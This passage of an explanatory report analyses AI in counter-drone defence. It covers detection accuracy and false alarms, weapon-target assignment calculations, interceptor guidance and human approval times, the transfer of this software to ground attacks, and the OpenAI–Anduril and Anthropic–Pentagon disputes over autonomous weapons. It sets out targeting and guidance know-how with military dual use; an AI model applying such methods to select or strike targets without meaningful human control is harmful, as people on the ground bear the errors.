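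### Unfamiliar drones, weather and recordings

In *AirGuard*, Luo, Chu and colleagues (2026) trained such a network on simulated radar echoes from six kinds of drone and nine kinds of bird, and it correctly labelled more than 98 per cent of the examples of each kind. They then trained it on just two quadcopters, a crow and an eagle. It still recognised a third quadcopter, but only 67 per cent of the examples of a six-rotor drone and 4.5 per cent of those of a large electric passenger aircraft. It classified the rest as birds. With three varied aircraft and three birds in the training data, accuracy was at least 88 per cent for every kind. More varied data evidently solves much of the problem, but defenders may have no recordings of a new enemy model when it first appears.

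Weather can have just as large an effect. Levy Birkental and colleagues added artificial fog of ten thicknesses to a standard set of drone videos. Their detector found 92 per cent of the drones in clear images and 38 per cent in the third-lightest fog. Its mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that rises with drones found and falls with false detections, dropped from 0.96 in clear air to 0.05 in the thickest fog. A second detector, trained on a mixture of clear and foggy images, scored 0.83 in moderate fog, where the first had scored 0.23. It did slightly worse than the first in clear air and also failed in the thickest fog. The test was somewhat harsh, because the artificial fog was densest in the middle of the picture, where most of the drones were. Scores were higher with evenly spread fog but followed the same pattern.

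The acoustic detector's detection rate fell less on outside recordings. Reuter and colleagues report that it detected 92 per cent of drone clips from their own equipment and an average of 82.5 per cent across five outside collections, with 66 per cent on the hardest collection.

Some of the highest published scores come from a flaw in the testing. Researchers often cut a recording into short pieces, then use some for training and others for testing. A classifier can then succeed by recognising the recording rather than the drone. *Securing the Skies* lists several radio classifiers with accuracies above 99 per cent on the public DroneRF collection. Shulman (2026), in *How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?*, found that DroneRF contains only four independent recordings of each of two drone models, one of a third, and one of background signals. When pieces of the same recording appeared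 in both training and test data, Shulman's classifier scored 0.74 out of 1 at telling the first two models apart. When Shulman held back whole recordings for the test, the score fell to 0.46, no better than guessing. The score for detecting whether any drone was present barely changed, but DroneRF has only one background recording, so it cannot show whether that result would hold elsewhere.

Classifiers can score highly without this flaw, at least in easy conditions. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *FMCW Radar Micro-Doppler UAV Classification via Compact Depthwise CNN*, kept whole recordings out of the training data and still identified six drone models with 98 per cent accuracy from real radar data. But the drones were only 8 to 12 metres from the radar. When they used recordings with more varied radar settings, the classifier mistook 40 per cent of the samples from one recording of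 a DJI Mavic 2 for a DJI Phantom.

Most radio classifiers also can only assign a drone to a type in their training data, according to *Incremental Learning-Based Open-Set Classification of Unknown UAVs via RF Signal Semantics* (Liu, 2026), so they label a new drone model as an old one. Liu's system instead sets unknown signals aside and groups them into new types that it can learn later.

### Why most alerts can be false

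Even a classifier that keeps its accuracy in the field can produce mostly false alerts, because hostile drones are rare compared with everything else in the sky. Suppose the depot's sensors record 10,000 tracks a day, of which 10 are hostile drones, and a classifier is right 99 per cent of the time on both hostile and harmless tracks. On average, it flags 9.9 of the hostile drones and 99.9 of the 9,990 harmless tracks, so about 9 per cent of its alerts are real (9.9 out of 109.8).

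A second sensor can greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose it is as accurate as the first, its mistakes are independent of the first sensor's, and the system raises an alert only when both flag the same track as hostile. The pair then flags 98 per cent of hostile drones (0.99 × 0.99) but only one in 10,000 of the other tracks (0.01 × 0.01). The table compares this with less favourable cases.

| Rule for raising an alert | Hostile drones flagged, of 10 | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real |
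|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 9.9 | 100 | 9% |
| Both sensors agree, independent errors | 9.8 | 1 | 91% |
| Either sensor is enough, independent errors | 10.0 | 199 | 5% |
| Both agree, but the second repeats a fifth of the first's false alarms | 9.8 | 20 | 33% |
| Both agree, but fog cuts the second sensor's detection rate to 40% | 4.0 | 1 | 80% |

The benefit of combining readings depends heavily on whether their errors are independent. A large gliding bird, for example, might fool both a radar and a distant camera. Errors in repeated readings from the same sensor are often even less independent. When Yang and colleagues averaged nine successive samples from each recording, their score rose only from 98.4 to 98.8 per cent, whereas nine independent samples would have removed nearly all the errors.

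In fog, requiring the sensors to agree means the crew gets few false alerts but misses six of the ten hostile drones. A system could avoid these misses by relying less on the camera when visibility is poor, though this would cause more false alerts.

Reuter and colleagues calculate that a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent means about 36 false one-second detections an hour, which they consider probably too many for a microphone system used alone. The rate at a given site could be far above the average, because clips of washing machines, chainsaws and insects set off their detector 14 to 17 per cent of the time.

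### Friend, foe and intent

The calculation so far treats every drone as hostile, but these sensors mostly establish whether an object is a drone, not whether it is hostile. Suppose 200 of the 9,990 harmless tracks are also drones, such as the army's own scouts or a surveyor's quadcopter. Two accurate sensors would agree that about 196 of them are drones. The crew would then receive about 207 alerts a day. Nearly all the alerts would correctly identify a drone, but fewer than 10 would be for hostile ones. Better classifiers or a third sensor of the same kind would not reduce the number of alerts for harmless drones.

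Software recognises friendly drones mainly by matching its tracks to the positions and identities they report by radio. Luo and colleagues assume that cooperative drones will make such reports. An object that reports nothing may belong to an enemy, an ally whose transmitter is broken, or a hobbyist who ignores the rules. Software can tell friend from enemy by a drone's model only if just one side flies that model, and both sides in a war may buy the same commercial quadcopters.

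Intent is harder still to identify, because a sensor can record only its outward signs, such as a course towards the depot or a visible load. *SimD3* (Pandat, Muvva and colleagues, 2026) describes computer-generated training images of 15 drone models, eight of them carrying loads such as boxes, bags or guns. The images are meant partly to help separate harmless drones from malicious ones, but a closed box looks the same whether it holds medicine or explosives. Radio receivers give little help, because American counter-drone systems analyse how a signal is sent and discard its content, which federal law protects.

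The crew therefore needs information that the sensors do not provide, such as flight plans, the positions of its own forces and intelligence warnings. Commanders can also close an area to friendly flights, so that any drone there is probably hostile, but they often cannot do this near a town or an airport.

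## How software assigns weapons and guides interceptors

Once a crew has a track and a likely identity for each object, it has to choose a weapon for each hostile drone and then hit the drone. Software can now do most of both jobs. It can plan the defence against a large raid in under a second, and some interceptor drones can find their target and steer the last stretch by themselves. Makers of the newest interceptors generally say that a person still approves each attack. However, that person may approve it before anyone has looked closely at the target, and may have only a few seconds to decide during a large raid.

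### Which weapon for which drone

Engineers call the choice of weapons the weapon-target assignment problem. Each drone j has a value V(j), which can stand for the damage it would do if it got through. Each weapon i has a probability p(i,j) of stopping drone j. Pytlak, Kisiel and colleagues (2026), in *On Solving Large Scale Dynamic Weapon Target Assignment Problems*, give the standard form, in which each weapon fires once and the best plan makes this sum as small as possible:

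expected surviving value = Σⱼ V(j) × Πᵢ (1 − p(i,j))

The product Π multiplies the miss chances of the weapons sent at drone j, which gives the chance that the drone survives them all. The sum Σ adds up the results for all the drones.

Suppose three drones approach the depot. Drone A is heading for the fuel tanks and would do $10 million of damage, B is heading for parked trucks and would do $6 million, and C is heading for a shed and would do $2 million. The crew has four interceptors, each with a 60 per cent chance of stopping whichever drone it is fired at.

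| Interceptors sent at A, B and C | Expected damage ($ million) |
|---|---|
| 2, 2, 0 | 1.6 + 0.96 + 2 = 4.56 |
| 2, 1, 1 | 1.6 + 2.4 + 0.8 = 4.80 |
| 3, 1, 0 | 0.64 + 2.4 + 2 = 5.04 |
| 1, 2, 1 | 4 + 0.96 + 0.8 = 5.76 |
| 4, 0, 0 | 0.26 + 6 + 2 = 8.26 |

With identical interceptors, the crew can find the best plan by assigning each one in turn to wherever it would prevent the most damage. The first prevents $6 million at A (0.6 × 10), and the second prevents $3.6 million at B. The third prevents the most, $2.4 million, as a second shot at A, which has a 40 per cent chance of surviving the first. The fourth would prevent $1.44 million at B but only $1.2 million at C, so the best plan is to fire none at C.

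People largely determine this result when they set the values, perhaps long before the raid. If the shed were worth $2.5 million, the best plan would send one interceptor at C and only one at B. If soldiers had started sleeping in the shed and nobody had updated its value, the software would still let C through.

The formula also leaves out the cost of firing. The fourth interceptor prevents $1.44 million of expected damage, which justifies using a cheap drone but not a $4 million Patriot. Pytlak and colleagues note that the basic version uses every available weapon, and suggest adding the cost of each shot. The formula omits falling debris too, so software would not delay an attack to protect populated areas unless someone added that risk to the calculation. A Ukrainian crew told UNITED24 Media that it tries to let a Shahed pass such areas before attacking, because the drone might fall on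 a house without exploding.

### Large raids and second shots

There are 81 ways (3⁴) to assign four different interceptors to three drones. With twenty of each, there are about 10²⁶ ways, far too many to check one by one. The problem is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method guaranteed to solve every large case quickly. Engineers have therefore often used approximate methods, such as choosing the best single shot, then the next best, and so on.

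That shortcut can fail when the weapons differ. Suppose a Shahed and a jet-powered drone would each do $10 million of damage. A fast interceptor has a 90 per cent chance of stopping the Shahed and an 80 per cent chance of stopping the jet, while a slow one has an 80 per cent chance against the Shahed and 10 per cent against the jet. The best single shot is the fast interceptor against the Shahed, but this leaves the slow one for the jet, and the expected damage is $10 million. Swapping the interceptors reduces it to $4 million.

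Newer methods avoid many of these mistakes without checking every plan. They start with a few promising groups of weapons for each drone and add others only if they could improve the overall result. Pytlak and colleagues say that solving the original form of the problem takes at least several tens of minutes with 200 weapons and 200 targets. The best of the newer methods solved a case twice that size in about half a second on a desktop computer. It needed about three minutes for 10,000 of each, although some smaller cases with more weapons than targets took longer. Computing time is no longer a serious obstacle for a raid of a few hundred drones.

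Planning is harder when the situation changes as interceptors miss and new drones arrive. A perfect plan would have to cover every combination of surviving drones, and 30 drones allow about a billion combinations. Pytlak and colleagues' method instead plans several rounds ahead, carries out only the first, observes which targets survived and plans again. In the depot example, the crew could send one interceptor each at A and B, see the result, then decide how to use the other two. That would reduce the expected damage from $4.56 million to about $3.03 million, because the crew would not fire again at a drone it had already stopped.

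In their simulations, this approach roughly halved the surviving value when there were 400 weapons and 400 targets. With 20 weapons and 80 targets it made almost no difference, since nearly every shot already had a worthwhile target. The simulations assumed that no new targets appeared and that the planner knew each weapon's chance of a hit. In practice, those chances change when the enemy brings in a new drone. They also depend on the interceptor's flight path. *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025), which applies a large language model to the problem, calls this difficulty the coupling of assignment and guidance.

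Checking whether an interceptor hit before firing another also takes time. Euromaidan Press describes a Ukrainian crew that saw its interceptor explode beside a Russian reconnaissance drone and then waited minutes for radar to confirm the hit. A crew defending against a Shahed three minutes away might have to fire again before getting that confirmation.

### Lattice and the Yuma demonstration

The US Army chose Anduril's Lattice software for counter-drone fire control in October 2025. According to Defense-Aerospace's *Anduril Wins Army Counter-UAS Fire-Control Competition* (2025), the software takes in tracks from radars, cameras and radio receivers, calculates how to hit each target, "recommends or assigns" weapons and records the results. It is due to replace FAAD C2, an older Northrop Grumman program, in the counter-drone role. Existing radars and weapons stay in service, so the first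 change for crews is a new screen with decision aids.

Software that only recommends weapons keeps a human in the loop, but software that assigns them may leave the operator only to supervise. It is unclear from the description which kind a unit will use.

*Army, DIU Select Anduril to Advance Next-Generation Counter-UAS Fire Control Capabilities* (Ames, 2025), the Army's announcement, says that the competition tested products in "a realistic operational environment" but gives no results. The best-known figures come from Anduril, which announced on 10 November 2025 that the Army had also selected Lattice for the Integrated Battle Command System Maneuver (IBCS-M) programme, a mobile command system for counter-drone units. Its press release, reprinted by ASDNews as *Anduril Selected for US Army's Integrated Battle Command System Maneuver Program*, says that during a seven-day trial at Yuma Proving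 Ground in Arizona, Lattice connected "within hours" to a sensor and a weapon that the company had not known about beforehand, and that live-fire interceptions "achieved four out of four kills".

The quick connection is useful because armies buy equipment from many manufacturers and often struggle to make it work together. Four hits are weaker evidence of accuracy, since a system that hit only 60 per cent of its targets would still score four out of four in about one test in eight. The release omits the type and speed of the targets, whether they arrived together, the weather, any jamming, the number of false alarms and who approved the shots. Without those details, the test is poor evidence of how the system would perform in a saturation attack, the danger the release opens with.

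DefenseScoop's *Army picks Anduril to provide next-gen fire control platform for IBCS-M program* (2025) attributes the results to the company. Anduril's release described "autonomy-enhanced fire control", which could mean anything from a suggested weapon to an automatic launch. NextGen Defense went further, reporting that Lattice had worked "to autonomously detect, track, and intercept" drones. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's *US Army Selects Anduril's AI Lattice Platform for Autonomous Counter-Drone Operations* makes a similar claim.

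In May 2026 an exercise in Lithuania connected more than 30 sensors and weapons through Lattice. *Anduril's Lattice is now the Army's drone-killing brain*, a critical commentary in the Columbus Free Press, warns that human approval could become "a procedural checkbox" on a decision the software has in effect already made. The commentary cites no case in which Lattice fired without approval. But the release advertises "a single operator" handling several threats at once, which raises the question of how closely that operator can examine each one.

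### From launch to impact

Merops is an American counter-drone system made by Perennial Autonomy, formerly Project Eagle, a company founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. The launcher fits on a truck, and the interceptor, a small drone called the Surveyor, has flown in Ukraine since 2025. The US Army sent thousands of the interceptors to the Middle East during the war with Iran, according to *G‑TEAD Delivers Rapid Counter‑Drone Capability to NATO’s Eastern Flank* (Hepburn, 2026).

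An interception begins with cueing, in which ground sensors give the crew the target's position and heading. The interceptor then flies to the area where the two paths should meet. Once it is close enough, onboard software recognises the target in the camera image and steers the interceptor towards it, a stage called terminal guidance.

The table gives a rough timetable for a Shahed that radar detects 10 km from the depot. It assumes a launch time of 30 seconds, as UNITED24 Media reports for one Ukrainian crew, and an interceptor speed of 280 km/h, which EurAsian Times (2026) gives for interceptor drones. It also assumes that the two drones fly towards each other head-on.

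| Stage | Seconds until the Shahed reaches the depot | What a person can still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Radar detects the drone | 195 | Whether to point a camera at it or ask whose it is |
| Software proposes an interceptor | 185 | Whether to approve, refuse, wait or use another weapon |
| The crew approves and prepares the launch | 175 to 145 | Whether to cancel |
| The interceptor flies out | 145 to about 90 | Whether to redirect or recall it, if the radio link works |
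| Terminal guidance | The few seconds before impact, at about 87 | Whether to break off, if the design allows it and the link works |
| After a miss | 87 | Whether to launch again, for a hit with about 34 seconds left |

The cue is often imprecise. In LB.ua's *Drone itself is just ammunition* (2026), a report on crews training with Merops, a soldier named Luka says that programs showing a target's flight path can be off by a kilometre. Well-calibrated radar gives better data. With his unit's previous interceptors, the pilot had to search for the target on a screen from about 200 metres away. At the speeds in the table, an interceptor closes that gap in 7.6 seconds when overtaking a Shahed and in 1.5 seconds when meeting it head-on. Luka calls a hit under those conditions "a huge stroke of luck". Merops finds the target by itself from farther away, which his crewmate Dmytro says makes the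 job 50 per cent easier.

Interceptors differ in when they need a person's decision. Maria Varenikova of the New York Times watched a test of the P1-Sun, a Ukrainian interceptor (her report was reposted by the blogger JL, 2026, as *AI Is Making Ukraine Anti-Drone Systems Faster, More Accurate and Deadlier*). SkyFall, its manufacturer, had trained the software on more than 10,000 videos of Shahed interceptions. The software spotted a decoy Shahed long before the pilot could have and marked it with a green square. The pilot flew closer until he could see its shape, ordered the interceptor to follow it, and let go of the controls. He then pressed a button for the final attack. This sequence let him look at the target through the interceptor's camera before deciding to destroy it.

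The Ukrainian company MaXon has automated more of the process. *One click from operator* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) reports Ukraine's defence minister as saying that the operator selects the target with one click, and the drone then flies out, recognises the target and homes in on it. He said 95 per cent of the process is automatic. A person still chooses the target, but before the interceptor's camera has seen it, so a mistake in the radar track or its label is harder to catch. SkyFall says it is testing interceptors that launch automatically when radar detects an attack.

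According to a source close to Merops' developer cited in Annahar's *Drone vs drone* (2026), AI handles recognition and final guidance, an operator must approve every engagement, and Merops has downed more than 4,000 Russian drones. Pilots can also fly the Surveyor interceptor entirely by remote control, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Pentagon Deploys Merops Drone Interceptor System to Counter Iranian Shahed Threat*, so the total does not show how often success depended on automatic guidance.

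### How reliable the guidance is

Two American soldiers who took a P1-Sun course in Ukraine call push-button interception a "noble goal" but "economically and operationally divorced from reality", because it requires costly radars and cameras and relies on "temperamental AI models" (Bower and Martire, 2026, *Interceptor Training and Employment*). They wrote in April, two months before MaXon's first reported success in combat, which shows that the method can work but not that it works routinely or cheaply. SkyFall counted only dozens of AI-assisted hits between November and June, among thousands of interceptions.

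American tests in July support some of the soldiers' doubts. Perennial Autonomy was adapting its Bumblebee quadcopter to ram other small drones. Janes' *Bumblebee V2 UAS incorporates upgrades for air-to-air intercepts* (2026) describes one interception in which the quadcopter locked on to its target at low altitude and then lost it. An operator explained that the software has more trouble picking out a drone against trees than against blue sky. In a handful of other cases the quadcopter missed before eventually hitting. An official reported "marked improvement" but said the technology was "definitely not there yet".

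Bad weather is another weakness. The head of the Merops training project told LB.ua that no camera could yet handle it. An instructor objected that he had flown interceptors in hail, heavy snow and fog, but he had steered them by hand, without automatic target recognition.

### Why jamming moves the last stage on board

A pilot who steers an interceptor all the way to impact needs a working radio link throughout the flight. Russia has begun fitting jammers to its attack drones, according to Euromaidan Press. A jamming signal weakens with the square of distance, so it is 100 times as strong at 100 metres from the jammer as at one kilometre. The pilot's own signal, meanwhile, has usually been getting weaker since launch. The link is therefore most likely to fail during the final approach. An interceptor that recognises its target with its own camera can finish the attack without the link.

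Onboard guidance could also ease crowding on the radio spectrum. Bower and Martire report that, on the frequencies they used, congestion becomes a serious problem when more than six to eight aircraft operate in one area. Interceptors that don't need continuous video and steering commands could presumably fly in larger numbers.

Jamming also prevents the crew from calling off an attack. Interceptor drones have an advantage over most missiles because a crew can change its mind during the flight. The maker of the Interceptor-MR, for instance, says in DroneXL's *MARSS's New Drone Smashes Threats Out of the Sky* (2025) that an operator can abort the mission and bring the drone back if the target turns out to be friendly. Once the link is lost, the interceptor can only follow the instructions it already has. Designers can make it break off when it loses contact, but then the enemy could defeat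 it with a jammer. They can also let it continue, in which case the last human decision is the one made before the link failed.

### One operator and thirty proposals

Suppose radar detects 30 Shaheds together at 10 km, about 195 seconds away, and the depot has enough launchers and interceptors for all 30. If launching takes 30 seconds and the shortest useful flight takes 20, the operator has to approve the last shot with at least 50 seconds left. That leaves 145 seconds for 30 decisions, or about five seconds each. Russia's newer jet-powered drones reach 500 to 600 km/h. At 550 km/h they would cover the 10 km in about 65 seconds, which leaves half a second for each decision.

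In five seconds, a person may have time to notice that an object is on an airliner's route or matches a reported friendly flight, but not to check whether the software has chosen the best weapon, because moving one interceptor to another drone can change the best use of all the rest. It makes sense for the person to judge which objects are hostile and for the software to replan after each refusal, which takes well under a second.

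Individual approval means very little when the operator has half a second to give it. The operator could approve the raid as a group, for example because all 30 objects crossed the front together in airspace closed to friendly flights. That decision can be well founded, but it rests on evidence about the group and may miss an exception. If each object independently had a 1 per cent chance of being harmless, there would be a 26 per cent chance that at least one of the 30 was harmless. More operators could share the work, though each would still need time to understand the situation. DroneXL (2026) notes that neither SkyFall nor Ukraine's defence minister has said what happens to human approval when hundreds of Shaheds arrive faster than operators can authorise shots one by one.

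### What carries over to attacks on the ground

Attack drones can also use much of this software. The assignment formula needs only a list of targets, their values and each weapon's chance of success, so V(j) could be the value of destroying a truck. Engineers can train recognition software to find vehicles by using pictures of them, and terminal guidance then keeps the chosen object in view while the drone approaches. The aircraft and its flight controls may need changes, and commanders have to authorise a different kind of target.

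SkyFall tested both uses on the same forest range. In Varenikova's account, a pilot marked points near a moving minivan, and the AI shifted the aim onto the vehicle. Team members then walked around pretending to be Russian soldiers. The software located one, locked on and waited for the pilot to order a strike or tell it to stand down.

Perennial Autonomy makes both the Merops interceptor and the Hornet, an attack drone with a range of more than 200 km. Rozouvan (2026), in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*, cites a defence source who said that most Hornet strikes used AI guidance the company had developed itself. The company has clearly built automatic guidance for both air and ground targets, though this does not prove that Merops and the Hornet share code. Another drone, the Bumblebee, was used mainly for attack and reconnaissance before its maker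 adapted it to hit other drones.

Good performance against drones in the sky does not easily carry over to targets on the ground. The sky is a simple background, whereas vehicles and people can disappear behind trees or buildings. A Shahed also has a distinctive shape and, over Ukraine, almost certainly belongs to Russia, but a van may belong to either army or to a civilian. Varenikova reports that telling friendly forces from enemy ones remains a major challenge for the software, even when everyone in view is a soldier.

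Telling civilians from fighters is harder still, because the difference often depends on what people are doing rather than how they look. A farmer may carry a rifle to protect livestock, and a fighter may wear ordinary clothes. Soldiers are also forbidden to attack an enemy who is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, even if that enemy is still in uniform. More than 10,000 videos of Shahed interceptions contain no examples of these distinctions, and even a large collection of labelled pictures of people would often lack the information needed to make them.

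## The Anduril and OpenAI partnership and its limits

Much of the software used to bring down drones can also guide attacks on vehicles and people. A company that wants armed forces to use its AI only for defence must rely on usage policies, contracts and control over where its models run. OpenAI faced this problem when it agreed in December 2024 to work with Anduril on counter-drone systems. Less than fifteen months later, it agreed to supply AI to the Pentagon's classified networks, on the same day that the government cut off OpenAI's rival Anthropic in a dispute over autonomous weapons and surveillance.

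### The announcement of December 2024

The companies announced the partnership on 4 December 2024, in a text that ASDNews reprinted as *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership*. OpenAI would contribute its models, and Anduril its hardware and its command-and-control software, Lattice. They would train the models on Anduril's library of data about drone threats and operations. The stated goal was to help American and allied forces "detect, assess and respond to potentially lethal aerial threats in real-time". The companies would "explore" how AI could combine urgent data, reduce operators' workload and give them a clearer picture of the situation.

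The companies' promise to explore the idea did not commit them to a product, and they gave no budget, timetable or delivery date. They mentioned GPT-4o and o1, two of OpenAI's leading models at the time, only to describe what OpenAI makes, so it is unclear which models they meant to use. Defense One's *Can OpenAI power military drone defenses?* confirmed that they had not disclosed the financial terms. It also suggested a link to Anduril's new $100 million Pentagon contract for software that gathers and organises battlefield data. An Anduril spokesperson said OpenAI's language model could help turn that data into something operators and analysts can use.

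The partnership's stated purpose was broader than shooting down drones. The companies also listed "legacy manned platforms", meaning older crewed aircraft, among the threats. They presented the work as part of a race with China and warned that the United States could lose its technological edge if it "cedes ground".

By early December 2026, no public account showed that the partnership had fielded, or even tested, a counter-drone system with an OpenAI model. The work may be classified or may have ended without an announcement. OpenAI's models have reached the armed forces, but the known cases came through other agreements.

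### What a language model could do for the crew

A language model is too slow to steer an interceptor. Suppose it takes two seconds to process a description of the situation and respond. An interceptor flying at 280 km/h head-on towards a Shahed flying at 185 km/h closes the gap by about 129 metres every second, or 258 metres in those two seconds. If the final approach starts at 200 metres, the drones will have met or missed before the response arrives.

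The same two seconds matter much less in the command post, where they are about 1 per cent of the 195 seconds a crew has after detecting the Shahed at 10 km. That leaves enough time for the model to summarise and translate, and it could also draft the record of an engagement.

A language model might be most useful for telling friend from foe, because much of the evidence that sensors cannot supply, such as flight plans and intelligence warnings, is text. In the earlier example, two accurate sensors gave the depot's crew about 207 alerts a day, 196 for harmless drones and about 10 for hostile ones. If a language model checked each alert against the written records and cleared 95 per cent of the harmless drones, the crew would have about 21 alerts a day to examine. But if the model also cleared 2 per cent of the hostile drones, the crew would miss one about every five days. A fluent explanation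 of why the drone was friendly could make the mistake harder to notice.

This is a guess at the best use, since the companies published no design. They could also have trained a smaller, faster model on Anduril's sensor recordings. But the aims they announced, combining data and easing operators' workload, fit a model at the command post much better than one on the interceptor.

### The end of OpenAI's ban and the employees' objections

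Until January 2024, OpenAI's terms of service prohibited "military and warfare" uses, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). The company then changed its policy to allow some military applications, such as cybersecurity. In November 2024, Hays's *The new ‘land grab’ for AI companies, from Meta to OpenAI* described leading AI developers seeking defence work, in some cases by revising their rules or making exceptions. That month, Anthropic joined the data company Palantir to offer its Claude models to American defence and intelligence agencies, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan*.

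The Anduril announcement surprised some of OpenAI's staff. The Washington Post saw messages employees posted on internal forums that day, and The Decoder's *OpenAI leadership defends military use of AI against internal criticism* summarises its report. Some doubted that OpenAI could limit the technology to defence against drones, and asked how it would prevent its use against crewed aircraft or for other military purposes. One accused the company of playing down what it means to work with a weapons manufacturer. Others supported the partnership.

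OpenAI's leaders replied that the work concerned only defensive systems. They also argued that democratic governments need access to the best technology because authoritarian states will pursue military AI anyway. Some employees answered that the United States also arms authoritarian allies.

The leaders' reply described what the company intended, but apparently not how it would enforce it. The employees had good reason to ask, because the announcement listed crewed aircraft among the threats, and a program that summarises activity in the airspace would work much the same way whether or not an aircraft had a pilot. Anduril also makes drones that can carry out lethal attacks. There is no public record of what the partnership built, so outsiders cannot tell whether this work stayed defensive, although OpenAI's military work as a whole did not.

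### The 2025 contracts and the drone-swarm contest

In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The companies were to develop AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks, for various military missions. The Intercept later sued for the contract documents. All four companies had agreed to build prototypes that would improve "military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", and the contracts listed "autonomous systems" among the areas in which the companies would refine their models. "Autonomous systems" need not mean weapons, but the contracts' wording covered much more than defence against drones.

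The Pentagon then held a $100 million contest for technology to control swarms of autonomous drones by voice. OpenAI took part as a partner of two defence companies the Pentagon had selected, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026). Two people familiar with the matter said OpenAI's technology would only translate commanders' spoken orders into digital instructions, and would not operate the swarm, connect weapons or have authority over targets.

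OpenAI had moved from helping to stop drones to helping to command them, even if its role was limited to translating orders. Translation is a narrower task than choosing targets, but the two can be hard to separate. If a commander says "hit the trucks by the bridge" and the map shows two bridges, the software has to prompt the commander to specify one or choose one itself. The limit on OpenAI's role would depend on details such as whether the commander sees and confirms the translated order before the drones act on it.

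Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026) reports that Anthropic submitted its own proposal to the contest while negotiating with the Pentagon over limits on autonomous weapons. The bid shows that the company did not object to all work on military drones. It did not necessarily conflict with such limits, because a person who directs a swarm by voice may still decide what it attacks.

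Google withdrew from the Pentagon's drone swarm contest after its proposal had been among the successful ones. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reports that the company told the government on 11 February. The decision followed an internal ethics review, which suggests but does not prove that ethics played a part. Google had dropped its general ban on AI for weapons and surveillance in 2025, so a case-by-case review may have stopped a project that its published rules no longer excluded. The company continued to do military work and later agreed to supply AI for classified networks.

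### Why Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

Claude was the first of the leading American models to run on the military's classified networks. Anthropic let the military use it for analysing foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations, but its usage policy prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to remove all restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped all but those two. This account comes from the undisputed facts in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

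Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. The company also argued that a promise to obey the law would give too little protection against surveillance, because AI makes possible things that existing laws were not written to address. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and repeatedly offered to help it switch to another supplier.

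The Pentagon's main objection was to a private company dictating how the government may use AI for national security. Defence officials said they had no plans for mass surveillance or for deploying autonomous weapons quickly, according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight*. They also feared that Anthropic would raise questions at a critical moment. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had once proposed that officials call the company in real time to request an exception to one of its limits. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

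Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, Thayer (2026) makes a similar case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that the military cannot base its plans on an essential supplier that reserves control over lawful uses. This is a serious concern for air defence, where a crew may have seconds to act and cannot wait for a company's answer. Anthropic's concern also applies, because a crew with seconds to act will miss many of the software's mistakes.

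On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk or possibly invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that could compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Judge Lin later pointed out that these threats treated the company as both a danger to national security and essential to it. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, with up to six months for the Pentagon and others to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, and formally designated it a supply-chain risk on 3 March.

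### OpenAI's agreement and its wording

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon a few hours after Trump's order. The day before, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff that OpenAI shared Anthropic's limits on mass surveillance and autonomous lethal weapons. *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Altman told a staff meeting on 27 February that the government would let OpenAI run its own safety controls and would not force it to override a model's refusal. Altman later called the deal "definitely rushed".

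OpenAI published the agreement's main terms the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the administration's name for the Pentagon. It listed three uses it would not allow, which it called "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. OpenAI claimed that the agreement had more safeguards than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. The table compares the two agreements, using Anthropic's terms from before the dispute.

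| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Usage policy prohibits lethal autonomous warfare | The model may not "independently direct" such weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| Surveillance of Americans | Usage policy prohibits mass surveillance | Contract prohibits intentional domestic surveillance, in wording added on 2 March |
| Control after delivery | Anthropic cannot change the model or shut it down | OpenAI runs the model in the cloud with its own safety software |
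| Detecting misuse | Anthropic cannot see the military's prompts | OpenAI says its software and security-cleared staff can check |

OpenAI has more practical means of detecting misuse, if the arrangement works as described. However, its published red line excludes all autonomous weapons, while its contract is weaker and excludes them only where some other rule already requires human control. The Pentagon's directive regulates autonomous weapons without banning them, so a weapon could comply with the directive and still cross OpenAI's red line.

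Those rules can also change. OpenAI says its contract holds the military to the laws and policies in force when the two sides signed it. But in the wording it published, only the sentence about testing refers to a dated version of the directive, while the one about human control refers to department policy in general. This became more pressing in June, when the president ordered the Pentagon in a memorandum to update that directive.

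OpenAI also relies on the cloud as a safeguard, arguing that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board, which the agreement does not allow. This argument is convincing for terminal guidance, when the weapon may have no radio link, but less so for choosing targets, because a command post can choose a target minutes before impact and send it to the weapon. A model in a distant data centre could answer within a few of the 195 seconds in the depot example. Preventing the use of a cloud model to choose targets would depend on OpenAI's safety software, its staff and the contract.

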